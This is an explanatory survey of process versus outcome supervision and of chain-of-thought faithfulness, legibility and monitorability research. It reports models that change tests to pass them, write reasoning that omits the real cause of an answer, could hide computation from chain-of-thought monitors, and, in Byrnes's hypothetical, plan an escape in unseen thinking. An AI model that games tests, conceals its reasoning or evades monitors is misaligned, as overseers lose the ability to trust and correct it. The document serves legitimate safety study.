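# Process supervision, outcome supervision and the transparency of AI reasoning

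## Rewarding the answer or rewarding the steps

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Outcome supervision depends only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two on mathematics problems, where a program can check an answer and a person can check a step. They wanted more right answers, as well as written reasoning that people could read and rely on. Much of the argument since then has been about which kind of feedback makes that reasoning harder to read or rely on.

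### Reasoning in writing

A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text so far. Models of around 2021 did badly on problems with several parts when they had to give the answer at once. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models could do better if the prompt (the text a model receives before it starts to write) included a few worked examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also showed the working, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. They called the intermediate text a chain of thought. A trace is one complete sample of this text, including the answer.

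Writing out steps helps a model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that a model's success rate on school math problems dropped from 20.6% to 5.2% when they trained it to give final answers without any steps. The steps also appeal to anyone who wants to know what a model is doing. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

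They also read 50 traces in which a model had reached the right answer. The reasoning was correct in 48 of them, and in the other two the model had reached the answer by coincidence. The model had only seen examples in a prompt and had not yet been rewarded for getting these problems right. A large part of the dispute is whether rewarding a model for right answers makes such coincidences more common.

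### Two sets of labels for one solution

An invented problem shows the difference between the two kinds of feedback. A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 20 rolls, bakes 10 more, and packs all the rolls it has into bags of 2. How many bags does it fill? The correct steps give 72, 52, 62 and finally 31 bags. Suppose a model writes the four steps below instead.

| Step | What the model writes | Outcome label | Process label, every step | Process label, up to the first error |
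|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 12 = 72 rolls | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | 72 − 20 = 42 rolls left | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3 | 42 + 10 = 62 rolls | correct | incorrect | none |
| 4 | 62 ÷ 2 = 31 bags | correct | incorrect | none |

Step 2 mistakenly leaves out ten rolls and step 3 adds them back, so the final answer of 31 is correct. Outcome supervision compares that answer with the reference answer and applies the result to the whole trace, so it treats all four steps as correct, including the two false ones.

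Process supervision needs somebody to read the steps, and the two companies did this slightly differently. In DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something false or that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. Every step before it counts as correct, and that step and all later ones count as incorrect. Step 4 is therefore incorrect even though 62 ÷ 2 is 31, because each label depends on all the steps up to that point.

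*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases) and stop at the first negative. Later steps got no label. This was meant to make the comparison with outcome supervision fair. Outcome supervision already shows that a wrong solution contains a mistake somewhere, and with this cut-off, process supervision adds only the mistake's location.

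Without the second slip, the model still writes 72 − 20 = 42 but then adds correctly, gets 52, halves it and answers 26. Outcome supervision marks all four steps incorrect, including 6 × 12 = 72, which is correct. The process labels don't change. Outcome labels can therefore mark incorrect steps as correct or correct steps as incorrect, and a model that learns from them has to infer where a bad solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem, and they think it explains why process supervision did well in their experiments.

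Uesato and colleagues point out that the two kinds of label differ on the last step of a solution only when the answer is right but the trace is wrong. (A correct trace cannot end in a wrong answer, because they count the answer as one of the steps.) The bakery example has a right answer and a wrong trace, and one of their own models produced a similar solution. The problem was to find how far a bread seller fell short of a target of 120 crates after selling 20, 15, 12 and 18. He sold 65, so the shortfall is 55. The model put the total sold at 55, subtracted it from 120 to get 65, treated 65 as the number sold, subtracted again, and answered 55.

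### What a reward model estimates

People cannot label every trace a model writes, so researchers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labels and use its scores instead. Cobbe and colleagues introduced the outcome-supervised kind, which they called a verifier, together with GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. They sampled 100 solutions for each training problem, labelled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to output the probability that a solution is correct. They acknowledged that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still be labelled correct.

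The later papers call this an outcome-supervised reward model, or ORM, and its counterpart a process-supervised reward model, or PRM. In DeepMind's version both give a score after every step, but the scores estimate different things:

- ORM score after step *t* ≈ the probability that the final answer will be right, given the problem and steps 1 to *t*.
- PRM score after step *t* ≈ the probability that steps 1 to *t* are all right, given the same text.

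The ORM predicts whether the final answer will be correct, while the PRM checks the steps written so far. Part-way through the bakery problem, their scores should roughly agree. Few solutions that pass through 42 end at 31, so an ORM trained on many samples should give a low score after step 2, even though this trace was labelled "correct". Once the solution reaches 31, an ideal ORM gives a score near 1, while an ideal PRM gives a score near 0. Actual ORMs are not ideal, and Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that theirs agreed with the process labels more often than with the outcome labels it had trained on.

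To rank whole solutions, a PRM has to give each one a single score. Lightman and colleagues had their PRM estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give a solution a low score, even if its final answer is correct. A sound four-step solution might get 0.98, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.97, for a score of about 0.90. The bakery trace might get 0.98 for its first step, 0.10 and 0.30 for the two bad ones, and 0.90 for the last, for a score of about 0.03.

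Multiplying the step probabilities makes sense because labelling stopped at the first error, so every labelled step follows steps that had passed. Each probability is in effect the chance that a step is right if the earlier ones were, and their product is therefore the chance that all the steps are right.

Multiplying the step scores has a small drawback: it penalizes long solutions. Four steps scored at 0.97 each give 0.89, and twelve give 0.69, though no single step is any more doubtful. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this. Lightman and colleagues tried both methods, and the share of problems solved differed by less than one percentage point.

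### Imitation, selection and reward

A score has an effect only when somebody uses it, and labels can also be used without a reward model. Researchers used feedback on reasoning in three ways, which were often conflated in the debate.

The simplest training method is imitation. Researchers take step-by-step solutions written by people and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make it more likely to produce similar text. Uesato and colleagues did this with the worked solutions in GSM8K and count it as process-based because the model learns every step from a person's example.

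In selection, the model writes many solutions to the same problem, a reward model scores them, and the best one becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues chose among 100 samples and Uesato and colleagues among 96. Selection doesn't change the model that wrote the samples, only which trace a reader sees, but it can still go wrong. Cobbe and colleagues found that choosing from more samples improved results up to about 400 samples and then made them worse. They attributed this to large pools containing solutions that fool the reward model.

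The remaining use is reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that outputs with high reward become more likely. DeepMind's team did this by expert iteration, a method that goes back to *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). There a fast neural network learned the board game Hex by copying a slower search through possible moves, and the improved network then made the search better in turn. With a language model the loop is short:

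1. Sample many solutions to each training problem.
2. Keep the best.
3. Train the model on the ones kept, and start again with the new model.

Uesato and colleagues ran three versions, each with a different definition of "best" in the second step. The first kept traces whose final answer was right. The second kept the complete trace with the highest ORM score. The third used the PRM to build a trace one step at a time. It generated 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until the trace reached an answer or 15 steps.

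If only the final answer counts, the bakery trace passes, and the next model is a little more likely to write that 72 − 20 = 42. Under the PRM rule, a candidate with 52 should beat the one with 42, which keeps the mistake out of the training data. The ORM's score is harder to predict because it depends on whether the ORM has learned to check the steps or just the final number.

Imitation and reinforcement learning change how a model reasons, but selection doesn't. The difference matters for reading the 2023 work, because Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed and said they did not try to improve it by reinforcement learning. In their paper, "process supervision" means supervision of the reward model. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), nevertheless listed as a benefit that process supervision "directly trains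 the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. It might well do so if the PRM were used as a reward, but the experiment didn't try that. The solution-writing model did get one short round of training to teach it to put each step on its own line. It was trained on model-written solutions that were kept only if their final answers were right, which is, if anything, outcome feedback.

### Two objections and four dates

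The objection to outcome supervision is that it rewards unsound reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Process supervision draws a different objection, which is that it rewards steps for how they look to the grader, so a model may learn to write convincing steps whether or not they reflect the computation that produced its answer.

Both grew out of about fourteen months of work. On 6 April 2022 Ought, the organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit, published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an argument for AI systems made of steps that people can understand and supervise directly. Ought claimed almost no new ideas in it and mostly credited Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato for any it contained. On 3 August Lanham, an engineer who had moved into AI safety research, posted *Externalized reasoning oversight* on the forum LessWrong, a proposal to oversee language models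 through the reasoning they write down.

The experiments came after the arguments. DeepMind's paper, with Uesato as first author, appeared in November 2022 and was, to its authors' knowledge, the first empirical paper to discuss the distinction in these terms. In its experiments, both kinds of supervision produced similar rates of right answers, but rewarding only the final answer led to more faulty steps behind those answers. OpenAI announced its results on 31 May 2023. It used harder problems and far more human labels, and its PRM picked out right answers more reliably than its ORM.

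## Sound, legible and faithful reasoning

People in this debate who asked for transparent reasoning could mean steps that are correct and support the answer (soundness), steps that a human reader can follow (legibility), or steps that reflect the computation that produced the answer (faithfulness). A reasoning trace can have one or two of these properties without the rest, and an experiment that measures one may reveal little about the others.

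### Three short cases

A model asked for 12 × 12 may write that 12 × 10 = 120, 12 × 2 = 24, and 120 + 24 = 144. These steps are correct and easy to follow. But if 12 × 12 = 144 appeared many times in its training data, the model might also answer 144 with quite different steps or none. In that case, the steps are sound and legible, but the answer was already fixed when the model wrote them. Researchers call such reasoning post-hoc.

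Suppose a shop raises a $100 price by 10% and later cuts the new price by 10%. A model writes that the two changes cancel out, and answers $100. The right answer is $99, because the cut applies to $110. If the model actually treated the changes as cancelling, its trace is faithful but unsound. Such a trace is useful because a reader can see where the mistake is.

Another model has to name the weekday that falls 100 days after a Tuesday. It writes "vel vel" and answers Thursday. Readers don't know what "vel" means, but the model uses each one to store a day left over after 14 full weeks. If somebody deletes one, the model answers Wednesday. The trace is faithful in what it records, but it isn't legible.

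Each property needs its own kind of evidence. Someone who knows the subject can establish soundness by checking the steps against the problem, without access to the model. Legibility depends on the reader (a proof may be clear to a mathematician and to nobody else), so the evidence has to come from the people meant to read the traces. The text alone cannot establish faithfulness, because a model that multiplied 12 × 12 in the order shown could write the same three lines as a model that did not. To tell the two apart, researchers have to edit the model's reasoning, change its prompt, or examine its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text.

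### What trace error measures

In a 2022 DeepMind paper, Uesato and colleagues cautioned that written traces do not necessarily represent a model's internal reasoning, because most of that reasoning happens in the activations. They made an exception for strictly modular systems, such as those where a model selects some facts and then draws an inference from them in a separate context. They thought the caution mattered most in domains where a model might deceive people.

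The study measured reasoning quality by trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Annotators judged the written steps with a reference solution to consult, and nobody examined the model's internals. Trace error therefore measures soundness, and partly legibility, since annotators are unlikely to accept a step they can't understand.

In one example from Uesato and colleagues' paper, a model has to work out how many face masks a man uses in 2 days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A DeepMind model trained on final answers alone correctly calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. The arithmetic is correct but the wording is nonsense, and the paper counts the trace as incorrect.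 The paper notes that a model rewarded only for its answers doesn't have to write steps that people can understand or that are correct as ordinary English.

The garbled sentence may be faithful, since 6 and 2 may be exactly the numbers the model combined. A model could also learn to write flawless steps that have nothing to do with how it gets its answers, and its trace error would be zero. A lower trace error therefore means fewer bad steps, but it is not evidence that the steps produced the answer.

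### Lanham's three conditions

Sound and legible steps may be enough for a mathematics tutor, but the proposal that Lanham posted in August 2022 required more. She wanted to read what a model wrote before it acted, to catch reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as a plan to deceive them or to gain power. Even if the written steps are correct and readable, this method cannot catch a plan that does not appear in them.

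She therefore asked for "authentic" reasoning. She admitted that the term was still vague, but she meant it to cover whatever people need in order to trust that reasoning they disapprove of could not go undetected. Roughly, reasoning is authentic if people can read it, it is what leads to the conclusion, and it leaves out nothing important. Authenticity therefore combines legibility, faithfulness and completeness. It doesn't require soundness, so a bad argument written out in full would be authentic.

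Her plan had three conditions:

1. **Assess authenticity.** Researchers need tests that show whether a model's reasoning is authentic. They have one advantage here, which is that they can edit the written reasoning as well as read it, and so check whether a step is responsible for what follows. Lanham had drafted some tests, but said that they gave only qualitative evidence and that even all of them together were far from foolproof.
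2. **Create authentic reasoners.** Somebody then has to build models that pass. One idea was to give a model fewer layers, so that it could do less computation before it had to write something down. Another was to have a second network try to guess the answer from the model's internal state halfway through the reasoning, and to train the model to make the guess fail. Such models would also have to be reasonably competitive with ordinary ones if they were to serve as a safe alternative.
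3. **Oversee the reasoning.** Automated tools could scan the reasoning and stop an action before the model took it. Developers could also train the model on human approval of its reasoning, though Lanham warned that this might push it to obfuscate.

Oversight is of little use unless the other conditions hold. If a scanner finds nothing suspicious in post-hoc reasoning, researchers learn very little about the model. Yet a complete test of faithfulness would require an independent account of what the model is computing, and anyone who had that would have much less need for the written reasoning. In practice, researchers were able to look for particular ways in which reasoning might be unfaithful.

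### Editing the reasoning

Lanham took up this work at the AI company Anthropic and, in July 2023, published four tests with Chen and colleagues in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used an existing definition of faithful reasoning as reasoning that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Most of their experiments used one model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each. After each trace they asked the model for its most likely answer.

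Two of the tests check for post-hoc reasoning. In the truncation test, the researchers cut each trace short after every sentence, including before the first, and asked for the answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after the first of five sentences, the other four didn't produce it. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model's own reasoning correctly gave 7.2%. With the 24% changed to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

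For both tests, the researchers plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the trace they had left intact, and used the area above the curve as the score. A score of 0 means the edits never changed the answer, and higher scores mean the model relied more on what it had written.

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Right answers without reasoning | Right answers with reasoning |
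|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
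| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions and less than 10% of the time on the three sets of science questions. How much the model relied on its reasoning also didn't correspond to how much the reasoning helped. On the logic questions, reasoning added only about one percentage point to the model's accuracy, but the model relied on it more than on any other set except algebra.

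A changed answer is good evidence that the model used the text. It doesn't show that the model used the text in the sense a reader would take from it, and "vel vel" would pass both tests. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or corrected the inserted mistake. On ARC Easy the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so an edit was unlikely to change the answer, however well the steps described what the model was doing. Lanham and colleagues accept that, in principle, post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and reasoning that isn't post-hoc can be unfaithful. They treat post-hoc reasoning as a warning sign because nothing then ties the text to the answer.

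The other two tests check whether a chain of thought helps because of something other than its meaning. Every extra piece of text gives the network another round of computation, which a model might use for work it never writes down. The researchers therefore replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight sets and fell slightly on some, so extra computation alone did not help this model. The test can't rule out hidden work that the model does while writing real sentences.

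A model might also hide information in its choice of words or punctuation. To test this, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the opening of each trace, without showing it the question in case it improved the reasoning. They left the end of each trace alone because the last sentences usually give the answer, and rewording them would have shown nothing. The original model then continued from the paraphrased opening and answered. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against information hidden in the exact wording, though not against information that would survive a paraphrase.

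Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. They conclude that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But they also raise a simpler explanation for the drop, which is that a more capable model can answer more questions without written reasoning. Their results on addition problems fit this explanation, since larger models relied less on their written steps, and models relied on them more when there were more numbers to add. The comparison shows that large models need their reasoning less on easy questions. It doesn't show whether the reasoning misdescribes what the models do, and the researchers note that they had no independent way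 to find out what the models' internal reasoning was.

### Planting a reason in the prompt

Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), added a biasing feature to the prompt, rather than editing the reasoning, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. For example, the right option in every worked example might be (A). The model then gets a new question to which the answer is (B), picks (A), and justifies its choice with facts about the subject. If it picks (B) when the examples have mixed answers, the pattern caused the switch, and the explanation left that cause out. As Lanham and colleagues summarise the finding, the answers followed the bias, but the explanations gave other reasons.

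Planting a pattern in the prompt and checking whether the trace mentions it can reveal that a model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it got from the pattern. Truncation can't reveal this, because the model might still depend on every sentence of the trace. But the test only works for influences that researchers plant, and a trace that mentions all of those may still leave out others. Turpin's prompts were also designed to mislead, whereas Lanham's group used ordinary questions.

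*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) repeated this kind of test on three fairly small models. The three hints were a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, a hint in the prompt's metadata, and black squares beside the right options in the examples and beside the hinted option in the question. The results included only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the reasoning traces in these cases did not mention the hint. With the squares and the metadata, nearly all of the traces omitted it.

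They dispute what this shows. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. They offer several pieces of evidence:

- When they replaced the flagged traces with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model with the black squares. The model had been relying on the text even though it didn't mention the hint.
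- When they sampled many traces for the same question, some did mention the professor. For one model, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90%, though for the other two it stayed below half.
- Part of a hint's effect on the answer could pass through a trace that never mentioned it.

This is a fair correction to the claim that such traces are mere decoration, but it is less reassuring for anyone who has to rely on a single trace. If the model chose (A) because of the professor's opinion, a reader who sees only facts about the subject will misjudge the answer, even if another sample would have mentioned the professor. That is true whether the omission counts as unfaithful or incomplete. Extra samples also made hardly any difference for the squares and metadata hints, so those omissions look systematic.

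The rates also depend on what counts as a mention. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide, and it agreed with their own judgement 80% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is stricter, requiring a flag word and an explicit reference to the bias in the same sentence. A model can also become less biased without its trace disclosing any more of what influences its answers. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that training against one bias, a suggested answer, reduced biased reasoning from 43% to 27% on average across other biases and tasks. The trace doesn't need to mention a hint that no longer affects the model's answer.

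### Enough to catch misbehaviour

Much of the work since 2025 requires only monitorability, a weaker property than faithfulness. Monitorability is the degree to which a reader or automated checker can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues for automated monitors that read the chain of thought and flag suspicious behaviour. The monitor has to be able to read the chain of thought, which has to include the part of the computation that is relevant to the misbehaviour. The rest can be missing, and the reasoning doesn't have to be sound.

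A coding model asked to fix a program so that it passes its tests might write that the bug is hard to find and that it will change the tests instead, and then do so. The trace may not explain how the model found the test files or why it gave up on the bug so soon. That would make it a badly incomplete account of the computation, but a monitor needs only the sentence about changing the tests. Real models have produced traces about as explicit as this. Korbak and colleagues mention some that contain the words "Let's hack".

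They give two reasons to expect this to work. First, models need to write down their reasoning to do hard tasks. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information passes through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text. Results from later layers can reach earlier ones only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in that memory much as people do. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Training or circumstances might change this habit, so a monitor can use it but shouldn't rely on it.

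The 2023 results fit this picture. Lanham's group found that the model relied most on its written steps in algebra, where it did badly without them, and very little in easy science questions. But the faithfulness tests of that period don't distinguish between a model that needs to write out its reasoning and one that just tends to, as Korbak and colleagues point out, and the tests mostly use simple questions and answers. Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, its misbehaviour may not be visible, because it could write harmless steps and do the incriminating part in its activations. It's also an open question whether the most serious harms require long reasoning.

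A monitor with access to all the relevant material can still fail if it lacks the knowledge to recognise errors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had language models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three other models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect, using the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the tested models, the jury matched the human ratings 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one incorrect analysis, the model wrote that null characters (which mark the end of a piece of text) inside the input would make the program write past the end of its memory. The jury accepted this unanimously, although all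 the functions involved stop at the first null character.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues gave models factual questions with a hint from an authority, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed. This success is also hard to interpret, because a rule based only on the final answers did equally well. The reasoning may have added nothing to the monitor's accuracy, so a test of monitorability also has to measure how well a monitor does without the reasoning.

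## Three meanings of "process"

Advocates of process supervision meant three different things by "process". Ought meant the way a system divides a task into small pieces of work. DeepMind and OpenAI meant the series of steps in a written solution. Holden Karnofsky, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, meant judging the actions an AI proposes without waiting to see how they turn out. All three approaches can claim to be transparent, but each lets people inspect a different part of the system.

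### Ought's small tasks

In Ought's post, Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Outcome-based systems are optimized end-to-end, meaning that training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. Process-based systems rely on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". A process-based system therefore needs both a division of the work that people understand and feedback on each piece.

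Their main example is a literature review for someone who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt them. The process starts by specifying the question, such as which kind of iron and which benefits, and then searches for papers. It checks whether the people studied in each paper were similar to the person asking, whether the study was a randomized trial or a meta-analysis, and whether the risk of bias is acceptable. It discards papers that fail and combines the rest into an answer. If no papers remain, it broadens the question and searches again. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit this is far from a great process, but a person can check each part of it without knowing whether the iron eventually helped.

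Ought calls this kind of division factored cognition. It breaks a long task into short ones that each make sense on their own, so people can demonstrate the short tasks or grade attempts at them. Deciding how to split a task is another short task, so the system can learn to do that too. Ought wanted such systems partly for work where results come too late or never, such as forecasts over decades, policy and AI safety research.

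The other reason was safety. Nobody can write down a score that captures everything people want, so developers train outcome-based systems on a substitute that doesn't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. As these systems become more capable, they will find ways to raise the score that have nothing to do with the task, such as tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought would instead justify each component with an argument that it will do its own job well. Since no component learns from the overall score, none learns to game it. The post calls this "safety by construction", but claims only that people "may be able to avoid" the failure this way.

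The argument depends on the components being small. Ought concedes that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training selects whatever weights make the whole network work. It therefore wants to limit how much computation happens inside each black box and how much unreadable information passes between them. People can read a component's inputs and outputs, so they miss less when it does less computation in between. A network that has learned a few facts its supervisors don't know is less dangerous than one that has developed the equivalent of a new branch of science and can hide it.

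End-to-end optimization can undo all this. Suppose one network writes web searches, another picks out relevant passages and a third summarizes them, each trained on human examples. A developer could then train the first network to write whichever searches lead to highly rated final answers. According to Ought, OpenAI trained its question-answering system WebGPT this way. The answers may well improve, but the searches no longer have to be ones a person would make, or mean what they appear to mean. Ought says that such training can almost always improve a system on any one metric, but that it "messes with the meaning of the components".

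The extreme case is MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. Training tuned its three networks together to choose good moves, so the one that appears to model how the game develops doesn't have to represent anything a person would recognise as a position. Ought also points out that early vision and language systems had more structure and lost to end-to-end training. It hoped that a good process-based system might reject changes that made it less modular. This would require a fairly clear line between components that have their own role and those that don't, and Ought thought the pull towards outcomes was stronger.

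### Answering subquestions separately

Ought expected separate steps to also improve faithfulness. A component that cannot see the larger task has to base its answer on what it receives, so it is harder for an unmentioned influence to affect the result. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen, Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using an assistant model from Anthropic, where nearly all of them worked.

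They compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods that break a question into subquestions. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, the model writes subquestions about when each band formed, answers them with 1996 and 2004, and concludes yes. In one method, the model writes all the subquestions and answers in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a fresh context that omits the original question. Later subquestions can include earlier answers. At the end, the model receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an option.

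The researchers used 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four sets, two of which suit step-by-step reasoning. They adapted the truncation and mistake tests from Lanham's group and took a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer from Turpin's group.

| Average over the four sets | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
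| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score (higher means more reliance on the text) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

In the single-context method, writing subquestions alone tripled the share of answers that an inserted mistake changed. But it barely affected the truncation score, and it made the model more likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. Those two results improved only with separate contexts.

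The result for suggested answers is the most relevant to Ought's idea. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never saw the model mention the user's suggestion in its reasoning, so someone reading the trace would miss the influence that lowered its accuracy. That influence was greater when the model reasoned in one context. It lost 21.3 points with ordinary chain of thought, compared with 16.6 when it had worked examples but wrote no reasoning. A subquestion about the year a band formed doesn't contain the user's opinion, so the opinion shouldn't bias the answer. It can still affect the final choice, which probably explains some of the remaining 9.2-point loss.

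Factored decomposition, which uses separate contexts, improved accuracy less than chain of thought did. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought added 6.3 percentage points to that, and factored decomposition added 2.1. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them without fixing the problem. Another planted bias, where the right answer in every example was (A), made little difference to any of the three methods, so that test gave no evidence for separating contexts.

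The experiment covered one model and changed only its prompts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't know how training would affect the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. Training might teach the model to write better subquestions. But if the reward depended on the final answer, the model might also learn to slip hints into them, which is the erosion of meaning that Ought feared.

### Labels on one chain of thought

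DeepMind and OpenAI kept the direct supervision of steps from Ought's definition but dropped most of the task decomposition. Their steps are consecutive lines in one chain of thought, and each line is labeled for correctness. This approach is much easier to apply to an ordinary language model, which can keep writing solutions as before.

When one model writes every step, the separation between steps is lost. At each line, the model has access to the whole problem and everything it has written, so a hint in the prompt can influence a line without appearing in it. A later line can also cancel an earlier error. In the bakery problem, the model followed the false step 72 − 20 = 42 with 42 + 10 = 62, which happened to cancel the error. A separate component that received only 42 and 10 could not have made up for the missing rolls. It would have answered 52, and the mistake would have shown in the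 system's final result of 26 bags.

Step labels also don't limit the computation between one line and the next, which is why Uesato et al. exempted only strictly modular systems from their warning about internal reasoning. The reward model that predicts the labels is itself a large neural network trained end to end, and its reasoning is no easier to see than that of the model it grades.

People also had less control over how the work was divided in the mathematics experiments than in Ought's version, where they design or supervise the choice of subtasks. The model chose its own steps, and annotators judged whether each one was acceptable. Those judgments are enough to catch false statements, which is why step labels can give assurance that the reasoning is sound.

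Using mathematics made a fair comparison possible, because every problem has a known answer. But Ought had argued for process mainly where nobody can check the outcome, so rewarding answers is hardly an option. An experiment on school mathematics can't show how well people would label the steps of a thirty-year forecast.

### Karnofsky's approval in advance

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagined a company about a year away from building AI powerful enough to transform the world, and listed ways the company might reduce the danger. One was what he called process-based optimization, in which the AI has to write a plan for a task instead of carrying it out. Its reward depends on whether people approve of the plan, not on how the plan works out.

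The aim is to remove a reason for the AI to manipulate the world. A company that rewards an AI for profit may unknowingly reward fraud. If a person grades only the plan, the AI can raise its reward only by influencing that person. The AI can still fool them, but protecting a single act of reading and approving is much simpler than protecting everything that determines a company's profits.

Karnofsky says approval in advance is related to legibility but isn't quite the same. His example of legibility is an AI that has to design a much cheaper solar panel. It could hand over obscure software and detailed instructions for factory workers, and point out that its instructions have worked before. Or it could explain the engineering well enough for people to build the panel themselves. Approval in advance encourages explanations, since people are more likely to approve a plan they understand, but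 it doesn't require the AI to reveal how it arrived at the plan.

### A plan and a hope

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) writes that he first understood the idea from Ought's post, and that it took a 7,000-word exchange with Karnofsky to work out that Karnofsky meant something else.

His example is an AI that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. The AI thinks for a while and prints step 1, which is to list the technical approaches and their costs. It thinks again and prints step 1.1, which is to search the papers and patents, and so on. People occasionally audit one of the printed steps and use their judgement as the training signal. This approach is attractive because people seem to know what the AI is doing at every moment, since it is carrying out the step it last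 printed.

Byrnes objects that each printed step is itself the outcome of thinking that nobody sees. The AI might spend that time planning an escape and then print whatever would help. He calls the pitch "a sneaky equivocation between a plan and a hope". The plan is for developers to audit steps and train on the results. The hope is that the printed steps will describe everything important that is going on, which the plan does not ensure.

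He first assumed that some unstated limit on the hidden thinking would close this gap. He still thinks this may be right for Ought's version, but it is wrong for Karnofsky's. Suppose the AI brainstorms for five hours, no human can follow any of it, and the AI then proposes sending an email. That counts as process-based supervision in Karnofsky's sense, provided the AI had no internet access or contact with people during those hours.

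What makes it process-based is the way training works:

1. The AI thinks in isolation, where it can't affect the outside world, and then proposes an action.
2. In a small share of cases, people stop and judge the proposal without carrying it out.
3. Training uses that judgement to change only what the AI did since its previous proposal.
4. When people aren't auditing, the action can go ahead automatically, but its consequences never enter the training signal.

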